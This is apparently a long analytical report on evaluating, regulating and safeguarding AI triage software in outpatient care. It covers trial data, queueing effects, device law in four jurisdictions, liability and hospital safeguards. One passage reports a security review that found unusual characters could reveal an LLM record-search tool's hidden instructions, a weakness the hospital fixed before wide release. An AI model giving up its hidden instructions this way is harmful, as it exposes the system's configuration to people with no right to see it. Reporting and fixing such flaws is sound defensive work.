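The trial's largest gap is that it didn't measure diagnostic accuracy, repeat visits or harm. Consultations at these hospitals were already short. Basu cites a review of 67 countries, mostly covering primary care, in which average consultation length ranged from under one minute to more than 22 minutes. He argues that shorter visits aren't necessarily better. For example, a doctor with three minutes may skip the examination that would have revealed a sore scalp.

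Repeat visits alone probably wouldn't cancel out the time doctors saved. A second visit of 3.39 minutes uses up the time saved on about three patients, so an extra 32 patients in every 100 would have to return before the saving disappeared. Missed urgent illness is a more serious concern, and a trial of this size could hardly have measured it. If doctors normally miss a serious illness in one patient in 200, each group of about 690 patients would contain three or four such cases, and even a doubling could easily look like chance. Detecting a doubling reliably would take about 4,700 patients in each group.

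For now, Basu recommends using tools like PreA under clinicians' supervision. That is sensible, but supervision would take up much of the time saved. If a nurse spent one minute checking each report, the hospital would move a minute of work from a doctor to a nurse and save about five seconds of labour overall. This might still be worthwhile where doctors are scarcer than nurses.

### The slowest step

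Speeding up one step may help patients little if they then wait at the next. Chen, Cotton and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow Bottlenecks and Staff Readiness in an NHS Emergency Urology Clinic*, timed 80 patients' visits to a London walk-in clinic over two weeks in 2023. The clinic used no AI, so the timings show the most time a triage tool could save there.

The average visit lasted 2 hours 42 minutes. About 64% of that, or 104 minutes, came after the doctor's assessment. The other 58 minutes were spent registering, filling in a paper form, waiting for the nurse, being triaged and waiting for the doctor.

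If software made triage instant and a doctor were free the moment each patient arrived, the average visit would shrink by 58 minutes, or 36%. Triage software couldn't save more than that without also changing what happens after the doctor's assessment. The real saving would be much smaller, because software doesn't make doctors available. If it cuts ten minutes from triage while every doctor is busy, patients wait ten minutes longer to see one. A clinic as a whole speeds up only when changes relieve its bottleneck, the step that limits how quickly patients move through it.

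Tests were the main cause of delay at this clinic. Of the 51 patients with usable records, 23 had a scan, blood test or other investigation. They stayed 3 hours 17 minutes on average, compared with 2 hours 15 minutes for the others. Consulting a senior doctor seemed to add about half an hour, but that difference could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues suggest that future software could identify patients who need a test while they are still with the triage nurse. The test could then run during the 57 minutes that these patients spent in the clinic before the doctor's assessment. At best they would leave 57 minutes earlier, an average saving of about 26 minutes across all patients. This average saving is less than the 58-minute maximum for instant triage but looks more achievable, because it doesn't require a doctor to be free on arrival. However, software that ordered too many scans would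 lengthen the queue for the scanner and could make everybody wait longer.

The clinic's nurses described another bottleneck. One nurse handled triage as well as catheters and dressings, and whenever a patient needed a catheter, triage stopped. A chatbot could keep asking about symptoms during that time, but somebody would still have to measure blood pressure and test urine, so a second nurse might well help more than the software.

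### Shorter waits or more patients?

A rule from the theory of queues, Little's law, relates the number of patients in a clinic to how long they stay:

patients in the clinic = arrivals per hour × hours each patient stays

The arrival rates in this example are invented. If five patients an hour arrive at a clinic and stay for 2.7 hours, as in London, the clinic contains 13.5 patients on average. If the hospital cuts the stay to 2.25 hours, the average falls to 11.25, but the clinic still treats only five patients an hour because only five arrive. If it then accepts six an hour and the stay remains 2.25 hours, it again contains 13.5 patients. Little's law, which gives these averages, holds whatever order staff see patients in, as long as arrivals and departures balance over time.

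When software saves a doctor time, the hospital can use that time to shorten waits or to see more patients. The next table shows this choice for one doctor, using the doctor's total minutes per patient from the PreA trial and invented arrival rates. It assumes patients arrive at random and consultation times vary widely. Under the standard formula for such a queue, the average wait is the time per patient multiplied by *b*/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of time the doctor is busy.

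| | Arrivals per hour | Doctor busy | Average wait | Patients waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 12 | 90% | 39 min | 7.7 |
| Every patient uses PreA | 12 | 68% | 7 min | 1.4 |
| Every patient uses PreA, and the clinic accepts more | 16 | 90% | 32 min | 8.5 |

If a doctor sees 12 patients an hour, saving 65 seconds on each cuts the average wait by more than half an hour, to seven minutes. The effect is large because a doctor who is busy 90% of the time has little chance to catch up after a long consultation. If managers respond by accepting 16 patients an hour, the doctor sees a third more people, but most of the improvement in waiting disappears. These exact figures won't apply to real clinics, which have booked slots and limited hours, but a business case that includes both the seven-minute wait and the extra patients would still be counting the same saving twice.

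An average wait also can't show whether triage is working. If a nurse moves the woman with the headache ahead of a man with an old knee injury, her wait falls and his rises, but the average stays the same if their consultations are equally long. So good triage can be valuable without shortening the average wait. The average can also fall while urgent patients wait as long as before, and the averages from the Shenzhen simulation can't rule this out.

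### Fewer calls or less work?

In December 2026, Hughes reported that Duke Cancer Institute would introduce the telephone agent described earlier at all eight of its sites. According to Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, 75% of calls went directly to triage nurses before the pilot, compared with 26% with the agent. Yesil also gives a projected saving of 7,200 staff hours a year, about what four full-time nurses work.

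Out of every 100 calls, 49 no longer go directly to a nurse, but some may still reach her later, with a summary to read and a patient to ring back. Suppose a nurse used to spend five minutes on each of those 49 calls, or 245 minutes in total. If 20 of them come back to her and take four minutes each, she saves 165 minutes, about a third less than the drop in calls suggests. The share of calls going directly to nurses can also fall while their workload stays the same, if patients find the new line easier to use and ring more often.

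Neither the share of calls nor the projected hours measure how many urgent cases the agent misses. At five minutes a call, saving 7,200 hours a year would require moving 86,400 calls from nurses to the agent. If the agent missed an urgent symptom in one in 1,000 of those calls, a hypothetical rate, about 86 patients a year would be at risk. Yesil gives the example of a slight fever, which can be the first sign of a life-threatening infection in a patient on chemotherapy. Yesil urges hospitals to track whether the agent escalates the right patients as well as how much time it saves.

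Staff can also save time by passing work to colleagues. DIHI describes how Duke's endocrinology division set up a nurse-led team to handle hundreds of weekly patient messages, many of them administrative. This protected doctors from unnecessary messages but gave the nurses a substantial new workload. An evaluation that measured only the doctors' inboxes would have shown the saving but missed the nurses' added work.

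A cancer study at the University of Pennsylvania measured total care time as well as waiting time. Patients reported their symptoms by text message so that staff could assess whether they were ready for treatment. According to PC3I's *Text Message Intervention Can Help Reduce Time Burden of Cancer Care* (2025), this saved patients 30 minutes of waiting and 66 minutes of total care time. If the total includes the waiting, more than half of the time saved was not waiting time, and measuring only waits would have missed it. The researchers still need to fit the system into routine work and confirm the results.

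### Compared with whom?

Even a well-chosen measure needs a fair comparison. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) makes the most dramatic claims for AI triage. It compared three groups of 6,000 adults at an Istanbul emergency department. For one group, nurses used Infermedica, a program that asks follow-up questions about a patient's symptoms and recommends an urgency category. For the other two, they used established five-level scales, either the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester Triage System.

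Patients in the Infermedica group waited less time to see a physician. 4.4% of them had complications, compared with 7.2% in the Emergency Severity Index group and 10.3% in the Manchester group. Their odds of dying in the department were 61% lower than those of the Manchester group, with a plausible range of 53% to 68%.

There are good reasons to doubt these results. Boğa describes the patients as randomised but also calls the study observational and warns against drawing causal conclusions. The ethics committee approved it as a non-interventional study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient's visit. It is therefore unclear whether patients were randomly assigned to a triage system. If they weren't, the Infermedica patients may simply have been healthier. The hospital's nurses normally used a three-colour scale, so the study also didn't compare Infermedica with the department's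 usual practice.

The death figures are also hard to believe. Under the usual statistical formula, a range as narrow as 53% to 68% would require roughly 500 deaths among the 12,000 patients in the Infermedica and Manchester groups. That is about 4%, which would be very high for a study that excluded patients with unstable vital signs and counted only deaths in the department.

The study's exclusions and chart review make missed cases hard to find. The study left out anyone who visited the department more than once during the three weeks. If a nurse wrongly rated a patient as non-urgent and he came back the next day, he would not appear in the results. Physicians looked for triage errors in 300 charts per group, and a dangerous error that affects one patient in 500 would probably not appear in a sample of that size. The cost figures included staff time but didn't separate out the time staff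 spent correcting wrong categories.

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) followed people who used the Ada symptom checker in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network. Users stated what care they planned to seek, answered Ada's questions and read its report. The researchers then used health records and an email survey to find out where they went. Both the plan and the eventual behaviour are known for 717 people.

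| Type of care | Planned before using Ada | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency department | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 13.0% | – |

A panel of physicians judged the level of care for 382 people who didn't go to an emergency department. It rated 29.8% of their original plans as appropriate, compared with 64.4% of what they did. Some of these people would have changed their plans without Ada, because a symptom faded or got worse or because no specialist was free, and the study had no comparison group to show how many. The Xinhua cancellation figures have the same weakness.

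The timing of the changes suggests that Ada's advice had only a modest effect. Immediately after reading the report, 57.3% of people planned to see a specialist, up from 53.0% before. Among those whose plans the panel could rate, the share with appropriate plans rose only from 30.0% to 35.3%. Most of the improvement came later, after the app showed people buttons for booking services such as a video or telephone consultation. An easy way to book primary care may have changed more decisions than the AI's advice did.

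People had planned 96 emergency visits but made 152. Of the 96 people who had planned one, 37 chose less urgent care. If the other 59 all went, 93 people went without having planned to. Some of them may have benefited because Ada helped them recognise an emergency, but the overall increase would not help a hospital that introduced the tool to relieve its emergency department.

Cotte and colleagues did more than the other studies to check for harm. Clinicians reviewed 29 of the people who had given up a planned emergency visit and judged that 27 had been right to do so, but with so few cases, up to 22% of such decisions could plausibly be wrong. The researchers also looked for repeat emergency visits within 72 hours and hospital admissions within 14 days, among people who had given up such a visit and those who had gone straight to an emergency department. However, they searched only CUF's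 records, which would not show whether a patient had gone to a public hospital. They also learned what only 721 of the 33,746 invited users did, about 2%. They left the effects on clinical workflow for a separate paper.

### A stronger test

To measure the effect on a doctor's whole day, researchers need to randomise doctors as well as patients. Chen (2025), in *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*, registered a trial of this kind at one Chinese hospital and planned to include 210 doctors. For 140 of them, half of the patients with online appointments would get a link to a chatbot that would help them prepare for the visit, while the other 70 doctors' patients would get no link.

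In this design, comparing patients of the same doctor shows how the chatbot changes a visit. Comparing the 140 doctors with the other 70 shows whether the chatbot also affects patients who don't use it, for example because their doctor has more time for them or has got used to quicker consultations. The design could also give a fair measure of how many patients a doctor sees in a shift, a question that PreA's matched pairs did not answer.

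Chen also planned to record tests, prescriptions, admissions and follow-up visits. These records could show whether more patients came back when doctors finished sooner. The trial leaves out people who walk in without an online appointment. They make up about 30% of visits and may find a chatbot hardest to use. The registration gives no results.

Whatever design researchers choose, a credible evaluation reports these measures together:

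- Staff minutes per patient for every role, including time spent reading reports, correcting mistakes and ringing patients back.
- Patients' own time, including time with the chatbot.
- Waits for urgent and non-urgent patients separately, with the longest waits as well as the averages.
- The number of patients seen per shift.
- Urgent cases missed, including those in a random sample that the software didn't flag.
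- Repeat visits, emergency visits and admissions over the following weeks, at any hospital.
- The number of patients who couldn't or wouldn't use the software, and what happened to them.

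## What does the law require, and who answers for a wrong decision?

The evidence a maker must produce before a hospital can use its triage software depends largely on whether the software is legally a medical device. Software that books appointments is usually administrative, and device regulators don't regulate it. Software that assesses symptoms may be a device, in which case its maker must show that it is safe and works as intended. Many outpatient tools do both, and the same product can be a device in one country but not in another.

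### One app, three versions

Suppose a hospital app comes in three versions. The booking version shows patients open slots at the clinic they choose. The department finder recommends rheumatology after the woman with the headache types in her symptoms. The urgency scorer also rates how soon she must be seen, which determines whether she gets a slot tomorrow or in six weeks.

The European Commission publishes a five-step test for EU device law, last revised in June 2025 (*Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*, 2025).

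1. Is the product software?
2. Is it an accessory to another device, or does it control one? If so, it goes through the process as part of that device or, if it is an accessory, on its own.
3. Does it do more than store, send or simply search data?
4. Does it act for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it have a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease?

The booking version is not a medical device, because finding a free slot has no medical purpose. The urgency scorer almost certainly is one, because it analyses a patient's symptoms to predict how soon she could come to harm. The department finder is harder to classify. To choose rheumatology for a patient with a sore scalp, it almost has to predict, in effect, which disease she has, though its maker could argue that it only gives directions. Much depends on how the maker describes it, because under EU law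 a product is classified by its intended purpose, including what the maker writes in instructions and advertisements. If the maker advertises the department finder as a way to detect serious illness early, it is very likely a medical device.

Devices fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of rising risk. Makers of class I software can generally certify it themselves, but an independent body must check software in class IIa or above. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It belongs in class IIb if such a decision could cause serious deterioration, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Arteritis can blind a patient permanently, so on a plain reading the urgency scorer belongs in class III. But the European Commission counts only harm that is reasonably likely to follow from wrong information, so a maker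 would probably argue for a lower class.

A German appeal court has read these rules broadly. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg held that a dermatology app must be in class IIa or higher, although a lower court had disagreed. The app sends photographs of a patient's skin and answers to a medical questionnaire to a specialist, and lets patient and specialist chat. It had started out in class I (A&O Shearman, *Telemedicine software under scrutiny*). The court's description of the app's purpose does not include software judging symptoms. If other courts follow Hamburg, even a chatbot that only takes a history for a doctor to read could need an independent check.

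### Is outpatient triage "emergency triage"?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the makers and users of AI that it classes as high-risk. Triage software can be high-risk because its use appears on a list of sensitive uses, or because certain EU safety laws, including medical device law, already cover it as a product. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the product route applies only if the safety law also requires an independent assessment. This route therefore covers an urgency scorer in class IIa but not a tool that its maker can certify alone.

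The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission counts software that ranks patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if it makes no clinical assessment, along with a chatbot that rates the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service. The Commission excludes software that schedules medical appointments because it doesn't relate to life-threatening emergencies.

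Ordinary outpatient routing therefore seems to fall outside the emergency wording. A program that sends a man with an old knee injury to orthopaedics isn't triaging an emergency, but if it also rates his urgency, device law will probably make it high-risk. A reception chatbot is harder to classify. The parent of the wheezing child needed the Shenzhen chatbot to choose between paediatrics and the emergency department. A European hospital that relied on a chatbot for that choice would struggle to argue that the chatbot wasn't doing emergency triage.

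Another entry on the list, which could affect public hospitals more, covers AI that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential services, including health care. The European Commission's *Essential Services* classes software that ranks people for home-care hours as high-risk, but not software that only suggests who should assess an application. By analogy, a department finder would be exempt, while a program that rejects referrals or ranks a public waiting list might be high-risk. This is a guess, because the Commission gives no example of a hospital waiting list. Its guidelines are still a draft, and Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

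The high-risk duties don't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to two different dates.

| Software | Probable route into the high-risk class | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Booking version | None | – |
| Department finder that is not a device | None, unless its purpose includes emergencies | – |
| Outpatient urgency scorer in class IIa or above | Device law | 2 August 2028 |
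| Emergency triage tool that is not a device | List of sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Tool that decides who is eligible for public health care | List of sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |

Software already on the market on its compliance date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic that buys an urgency scorer in July 2028 and never changes it might therefore never have to meet the high-risk rules, although device law would still apply.

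The device route may also weaken. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's product list where few of the high-risk duties apply directly. The 2026 amendment moved machinery there, but not medical devices.

### What a nurse changes in Europe

A maker can't avoid the high-risk class by having a nurse oversee the system. The European Commission explains that a system's purpose determines its class, and that human oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk class. A tool on the list of sensitive uses can be exempt from that class if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. A score that rates a patient's health from her personal data probably counts as profiling.

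Splitting a product into modules doesn't do much to avoid the high-risk category either. If the modules' joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system. It still exempts administrative functions that are genuinely separate, so the law firm Osborne Clarke goes slightly too far in concluding that a single module with a listed use makes the whole system high-risk. A reminder service attached to an emergency triage tool could be exempt, but a booking module that uses the tool's urgency scores to decide who goes first probably could not.

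Once the duties apply, Article 14 of the Act will require makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. It names automation bias as a danger overseers must be aware of. Under Article 26, hospitals must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. CPME (2025), which represents European doctors, notes that users of high-risk AI must also monitor how it operates and, in some cases, inform the people it affects.

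The requirement for authority is valuable because Hart, the emergency nurse who rejected an AI alert, still needed a physician to overrule the charge nurse. However, the Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a case, so a hospital could train its nurses well but give them only ten seconds to review each one.

Some lighter duties already apply. Since August 2026, chatbots that talk to patients have had to disclose that they are AI, according to Validaitor, another compliance vendor. Hospitals must also help staff learn about AI, but the 2026 amendment clarifies that they needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

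### What a nurse changes in the United States

In American law, by contrast, a clinician who can check the software's reasoning may take it out of device regulation altogether. Congress changed the legal definition of a device in 2016. Software that handles appointment schedules is exempt as administrative support, and decision support is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitoring equipment.
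- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The agency now tolerates some software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

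An urgency scorer that shows a nurse the reasons for its score could qualify if she has time to consider them. A tool that warns of a possible stroke would probably not qualify, because a nurse who must act within minutes can't independently check the basis for the warning. An app that gives its score directly to the patient fails the third condition, because the patient isn't a health professional.

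Software that fails the test isn't always regulated. The FDA chooses not to enforce device rules against certain low-risk software, including questionnaires that use a patient's symptoms to recommend a type of health care facility. A department finder is close to that description, but an app that tells a patient with chest pain that she can wait to be seen is much further from it.

The American exemption gives makers a stronger reason to explain their software's output than the European approach does. But the exemption relies on clinicians using the explanation, and the Kenyan clinicians described earlier let more than half of the harmful recommendations through.

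Some states add their own rules. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and to explain how the patient can reach a human. The rule exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, and those that concern only administrative matters such as appointments. Oregon forbids AI systems to call themselves nurses.

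### England's safety cases

Britain puts many symptom tools in a lower risk class than the EU does. A symptom checker that counts as a medical device is in class I, or class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". It allows direct diagnosis if it names the disease, supplies decisive information for a diagnosis, or comes with claims that it can do a clinician's diagnostic work. For software that patients use themselves, an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis.

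Software that only directs patients to suitable care, such as a GP or an emergency department, is regulated more lightly. The department finder would therefore be in class I at most, and the urgency scorer might be too if it never suggests a disease. This is a strange result for triage, because the woman with the headache could go blind if an app rated her as routine, whether or not it also named a disease.

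Two NHS standards partly fill this gap, and they cover health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to makers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and keep a log of hazards. It must also write a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the remaining risks are acceptable.

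For the urgency scorer, the maker's log would include the risk that the app rates an urgent patient as routine, and the maker might respond by adding fixed questions about danger signs. The hospital would then have to consider its own circumstances, such as whether anyone reads flagged cases at weekends. If nobody does, a patient could wait from Friday evening until Monday even if the app worked perfectly. The standards don't set a minimum sensitivity, so much depends on the judgement of the two safety officers.

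### China's line between guiding and diagnosing

In China, whether AI medical software is regulated as a device depends mainly on the kind of data it uses. Under the national device regulator's 2021 guidance, it is a device if its core function is to process data from medical devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose. Software that works from what patients say about their symptoms is not a device. A reception chatbot could therefore fall outside device regulation even where it provides the only assessment before a patient sees a doctor.

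The 2022 national rules on online care forbid AI to take a doctor's place in diagnosing and treating patients, or to generate prescriptions automatically. The National Health Commission's 2024 list encourages software that recommends departments. A chatbot may therefore guide a patient to a department, but a doctor must make the diagnosis. This distinction is clear when a chatbot sends a patient to neurology, but less clear when it tells her that her headache can wait, because that advice in practice rules out several diseases.

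The four systems would probably treat the app as follows:

| Version | European Union | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | Not a device | Exempt | Not a device | Not a device |
| Department finder for patients | Depends on its stated purpose | Possibly a device, but the FDA may not enforce the rules | Class I at most | Not a device if it uses only patients' descriptions |
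| Urgency scorer for nurses | Class IIa or above | Exempt if the nurse can check its reasons in time | Class I, or IIa if it allows direct diagnosis | Not a device if it uses only patients' descriptions |
| Urgency scorer for patients | Class IIa or above | Not exempt | Class I, or IIa if it allows direct diagnosis | Not a device if it uses only patients' descriptions |

### Who pays when the nurse agrees with the software?

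Suppose the app rates the woman's headache as routine, a nurse approves the rating, and the woman goes blind. Medical device law and the AI Act mainly govern what makers and hospitals must do beforehand. Her compensation depends on negligence and product liability law, which varies by country. The table shows the general pattern.

| What happened | Nurse | Hospital | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse follows bad advice | At fault if a competent nurse would have noticed | Answers for the nurse, and for giving her too little time, training or information | Liable if the software was defective |
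| Nurse overrides good advice | At fault if she had no reasonable grounds | Answers for the nurse | Usually not liable |
| Chatbot gives bad advice that no member of staff sees | Not involved | At fault if it was unreasonable to rely on the chatbot alone | Liable if the software was defective |

In England, a court would ask whether a responsible body of nurses would have acted as this nurse did. The software's rating is relevant, but it doesn't excuse her if the screen showed that the patient's scalp hurt and a competent nurse would have recognised the danger. If the app left the scalp pain out of its summary, she has a much stronger defence and the maker is more likely to be liable. The NHS hospital would normally pay damages for her negligence, though she could still face her professional regulator.

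A hospital can also be liable for what its receptionists tell people. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a man with a head injury went to an emergency department, where a receptionist told him he would wait four to five hours, but a triage nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital had breached its duty not to give misleading information, and that it made no difference that the receptionist wasn't a clinician. A hospital probably could not avoid that duty by replacing the receptionist with a chatbot.

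Claims against makers are often harder because the patient has to prove a defect in software she can't inspect. A new EU directive will make these claims easier for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In China, a patient injured by a defective medical device can claim from either the hospital or the maker. But if a reception chatbot isn't legally a device, she may not be able to use that rule and may have to prove that the hospital was at fault.

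These rules can push nurses towards agreeing with the software. If a nurse overrides a correct warning, the record shows that she rejected it, but if she follows bad advice, she can point out that the software recommended it. A cautious nurse who is unsure may therefore accept the software's rating, even when her doubt is the patient's best protection.

### Lighter rules or stricter ones?

One argument for lighter rules is that patients are already being harmed while they wait for care. The man with epilepsy who died while waiting for a neurologist might have benefited from software that flagged his unanswered referral, and each month spent on certification delays such tools. Independent checks are also hardest for small makers to afford. GAIA AG, a German company with an interest in the outcome, argues that class I should remain open to low-risk software because the risks of software are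 mostly indirect and depend heavily on context.

The case for stricter rules is that hospitals and patients cannot easily tell when a triage tool is bad, and a maker who certifies its own product has little reason to look for flaws in it. A maker can also sometimes avoid scrutiny by describing the product differently, without making it safer.

We can weigh these arguments using the imaginary hospital with 1,000 urgent outpatients a year. Its nurses miss 34% of urgent patients, which leads to about 17 serious injuries a year. A good tool that misses 10% would reduce this to 5. A bad one that misses 70%, roughly the share that Claude and GPT-5.5 missed in the Medicaid messages, would raise it to 35. Suppose that an independent review takes a year and always tells good tools from bad ones. Suppose also that without the review, the hospital would use a bad tool for five years before noticing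 the problem.

Reviewing a good tool then results in 12 injuries, because patients go without it for a year. Reviewing a bad tool prevents 18 injuries a year for five years, or 90 in total. The review is worthwhile if more than about 12% of tools are bad. If bad tools miss only 40% of urgent patients, they cause 3 extra injuries a year, and that threshold rises to about 44%.

Real reviews are less reliable than this, and nobody knows what share of triage tools are bad. But the poor results on real patients' messages make 12% plausible for software that judges urgency. The calculation also suggests that regulators could gain more by speeding up reviews than by abolishing them. If the review took one month instead of twelve, the delay would cause only one injury per good tool, and the review would be worthwhile if just over 1% of tools were bad. A lighter check is reasonable for a department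 finder, whose mistakes usually delay a patient by a few hours or send them to a second queue, as long as the hospital doesn't also use it to decide who can wait.

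## What safeguards should a hospital run?

A regulator's approval doesn't show that triage software will work in a particular clinic. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers analysed 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three. A hospital therefore has to do much of the testing itself. Suppose the imaginary hospital from earlier wants software to rate the urgency of online requests from its 20,000 new outpatients a year, 1,000 of whom are urgent.

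### Before launch

The hospital first writes a list of hazards, as English hospitals already must. "The AI may be inaccurate" is a poor entry because it gives nobody anything to do. Better entries look like these:

| What could go wrong | Likely cause | Safeguard | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with arteritis gets a routine rating | She doesn't mention her scalp or her sight | Ask everyone over 50 with a new headache about both | Lead rheumatologist |
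| A flagged request waits all weekend | Nobody reads the queue after Friday evening | A weekend rota | Outpatient manager |
| The end of a long message disappears | The booking system cuts off the text | Send long test messages after every update | IT lead |
| A patient gives up on the form | She can't read the questions | A telephone number on the first screen | Reception manager |

Engineers should help write the list, because clinicians are unlikely to think of every technical fault. Duke's health system reviewed the security of Scout, an LLM tool that searches patient records. According to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), the reviewers found that one version relied entirely on another system to decide whose records a user could open. They also found that typing unusual characters could reveal more of Scout's hidden instructions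 than its developers intended. Duke fixed both problems before releasing Scout widely.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the software rates real patients as they arrive, but the staff treating them decide as usual, without seeing the ratings. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the value of such a trial with a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on old images, but 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients at the same children's hospital in Toronto. The model marked every kidney as needing surgery, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

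The researchers first suspected the cause was a difference in patients, since the new ones were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected hardly helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. Triage software could fail because of a similar mismatch, for example if its developers trained it on full sentences and the hospital's form sends it a list of ticked boxes.

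At the imaginary hospital, a five-week silent trial would cover about 2,000 patients, of whom 100 would be urgent. If the software caught 90 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. Clinicians who have seen neither the software's rating nor the nurse's should decide who was truly urgent, reviewing every case where the two disagreed and a sample of those where they agreed. If the hospital used the nurses' ratings as the standard instead, it would mark the software wrong whenever the software caught an urgent patient the nurses had missed.

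They should judge the disagreements between the hidden rating and the nurse's rating every day. If a patient's hidden rating is urgent and the nurse has booked her for next month, somebody has to tell the nurse. This doesn't spoil the trial, because the software has already recorded both ratings.

A preoperative clinic at Singapore General Hospital used a looser design, described in *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024). Five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions first, then put their questions to an LLM chatbot. If they had also asked a senior physician, they noted whether the chatbot's answers matched the physician's advice. This design is easy to organise, but staff choose which questions to ask, so they may never use the chatbot to check cases that don't worry them.

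Staff don't use the software during a silent trial, so even a good trial can't show that the software saves them time, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, or whether they would accept its mistakes. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) therefore treats a successful silent trial as grounds for a further trial in which clinicians stay in charge, not as permission to go live.

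The silent trial gives the hospital the data to choose a threshold, though a threshold chosen on one set of patients may give quite different results on the next. Kwong and colleagues aimed for 90% sensitivity, but in the second silent trial the model reached 97% and wrongly flagged 46% of the kidneys that didn't need surgery.

The threshold also has to match the hours available for review. At the lower threshold in the earlier example, the software flags 235 of every 1,000 patients, or about 90 a week at this hospital. At five minutes each, reading their requests takes seven and a half hours. If the hospital provides only four hours a week, staff read 48 requests and the backlog grows by 42 a week. After four weeks, staff would take more than three weeks to reach a newly flagged request. The hospital should find the extra hours or raise the threshold and record how many additional urgent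 patients it expects to miss.

### Rules that act before the model

Some symptoms are too dangerous to leave to a model's overall judgement. If a patient ticks "I am struggling to breathe now", ordinary code can show her the emergency number and alert a nurse before the model processes anything. The model can't lower the urgency of her request, though it can raise the urgency of others.

Utah uses such rules in pilots that let companies' AI prescribe certain medicines under state supervision. In a pilot for acne, the software must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In another, for psychiatric drugs, the software immediately refers patients with signs of suicidal thoughts or mania to a clinician, according to the office's summary of that agreement.

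Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes an objection that researchers made to Utah's pilot for repeat prescriptions: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In triage, too, a rule that searches for "scalp" won't help a woman who types only "headache". The rule has to make the software ask her whether her scalp hurts and whether her sight has changed. Since every extra question may make some patients give up, the hospital should save these questions for the few complaints where an answer would change what happens that day.

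### While patients are using it

Patients need a way to reach a person at every stage. In Utah's pilots, they can ask for one without giving a reason, and the state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to a person. Hospitals should do the same in their contracts. They should not pay a supplier for each call that never reaches a nurse, because that rewards the supplier for keeping patients away from staff.

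Every request also needs a time limit, including those the software marks as routine. The hospital might allow two hours for a flagged request and one working day for any other. When the limit passes, the request moves to the top of a particular clinician's list, and only a person can close it. Such a limit would have brought up both overlooked requests that coroners described, Allan Hamilton's email and Richard Moss's referral.

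Each queue needs a named person responsible for it on each shift, and a named deputy. If "the outpatient team" is responsible for rejected referrals, each member can reasonably assume that someone else has checked them. The responsible person's name should be on the queue screen, so that a clerk who notices something odd knows who to ring.

Patients who can't use the online form need a telephone line or a desk that offers the same appointments. Giving online patients first choice of slots puts everyone else at the back of the queue. The hospital can also put the telephone number field first on the form, so that staff can ring patients who stop halfway.

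If the form won't load, patients will notice, and the hospital needs a telephone number on its website and enough staff to answer. It is worse if the form accepts requests but doesn't deliver them, because a patient who sees "thank you" on her screen won't know to try again. To detect this, the hospital can send a test request from an invented patient every hour and sound an alarm if it doesn't arrive. After any outage, staff should compare the requests patients sent with those in the queue to find any that are missing.

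### Auditing the patients nobody flagged

To find the patients the software missed, the hospital has to pull out unflagged requests and have a clinician judge them afresh.

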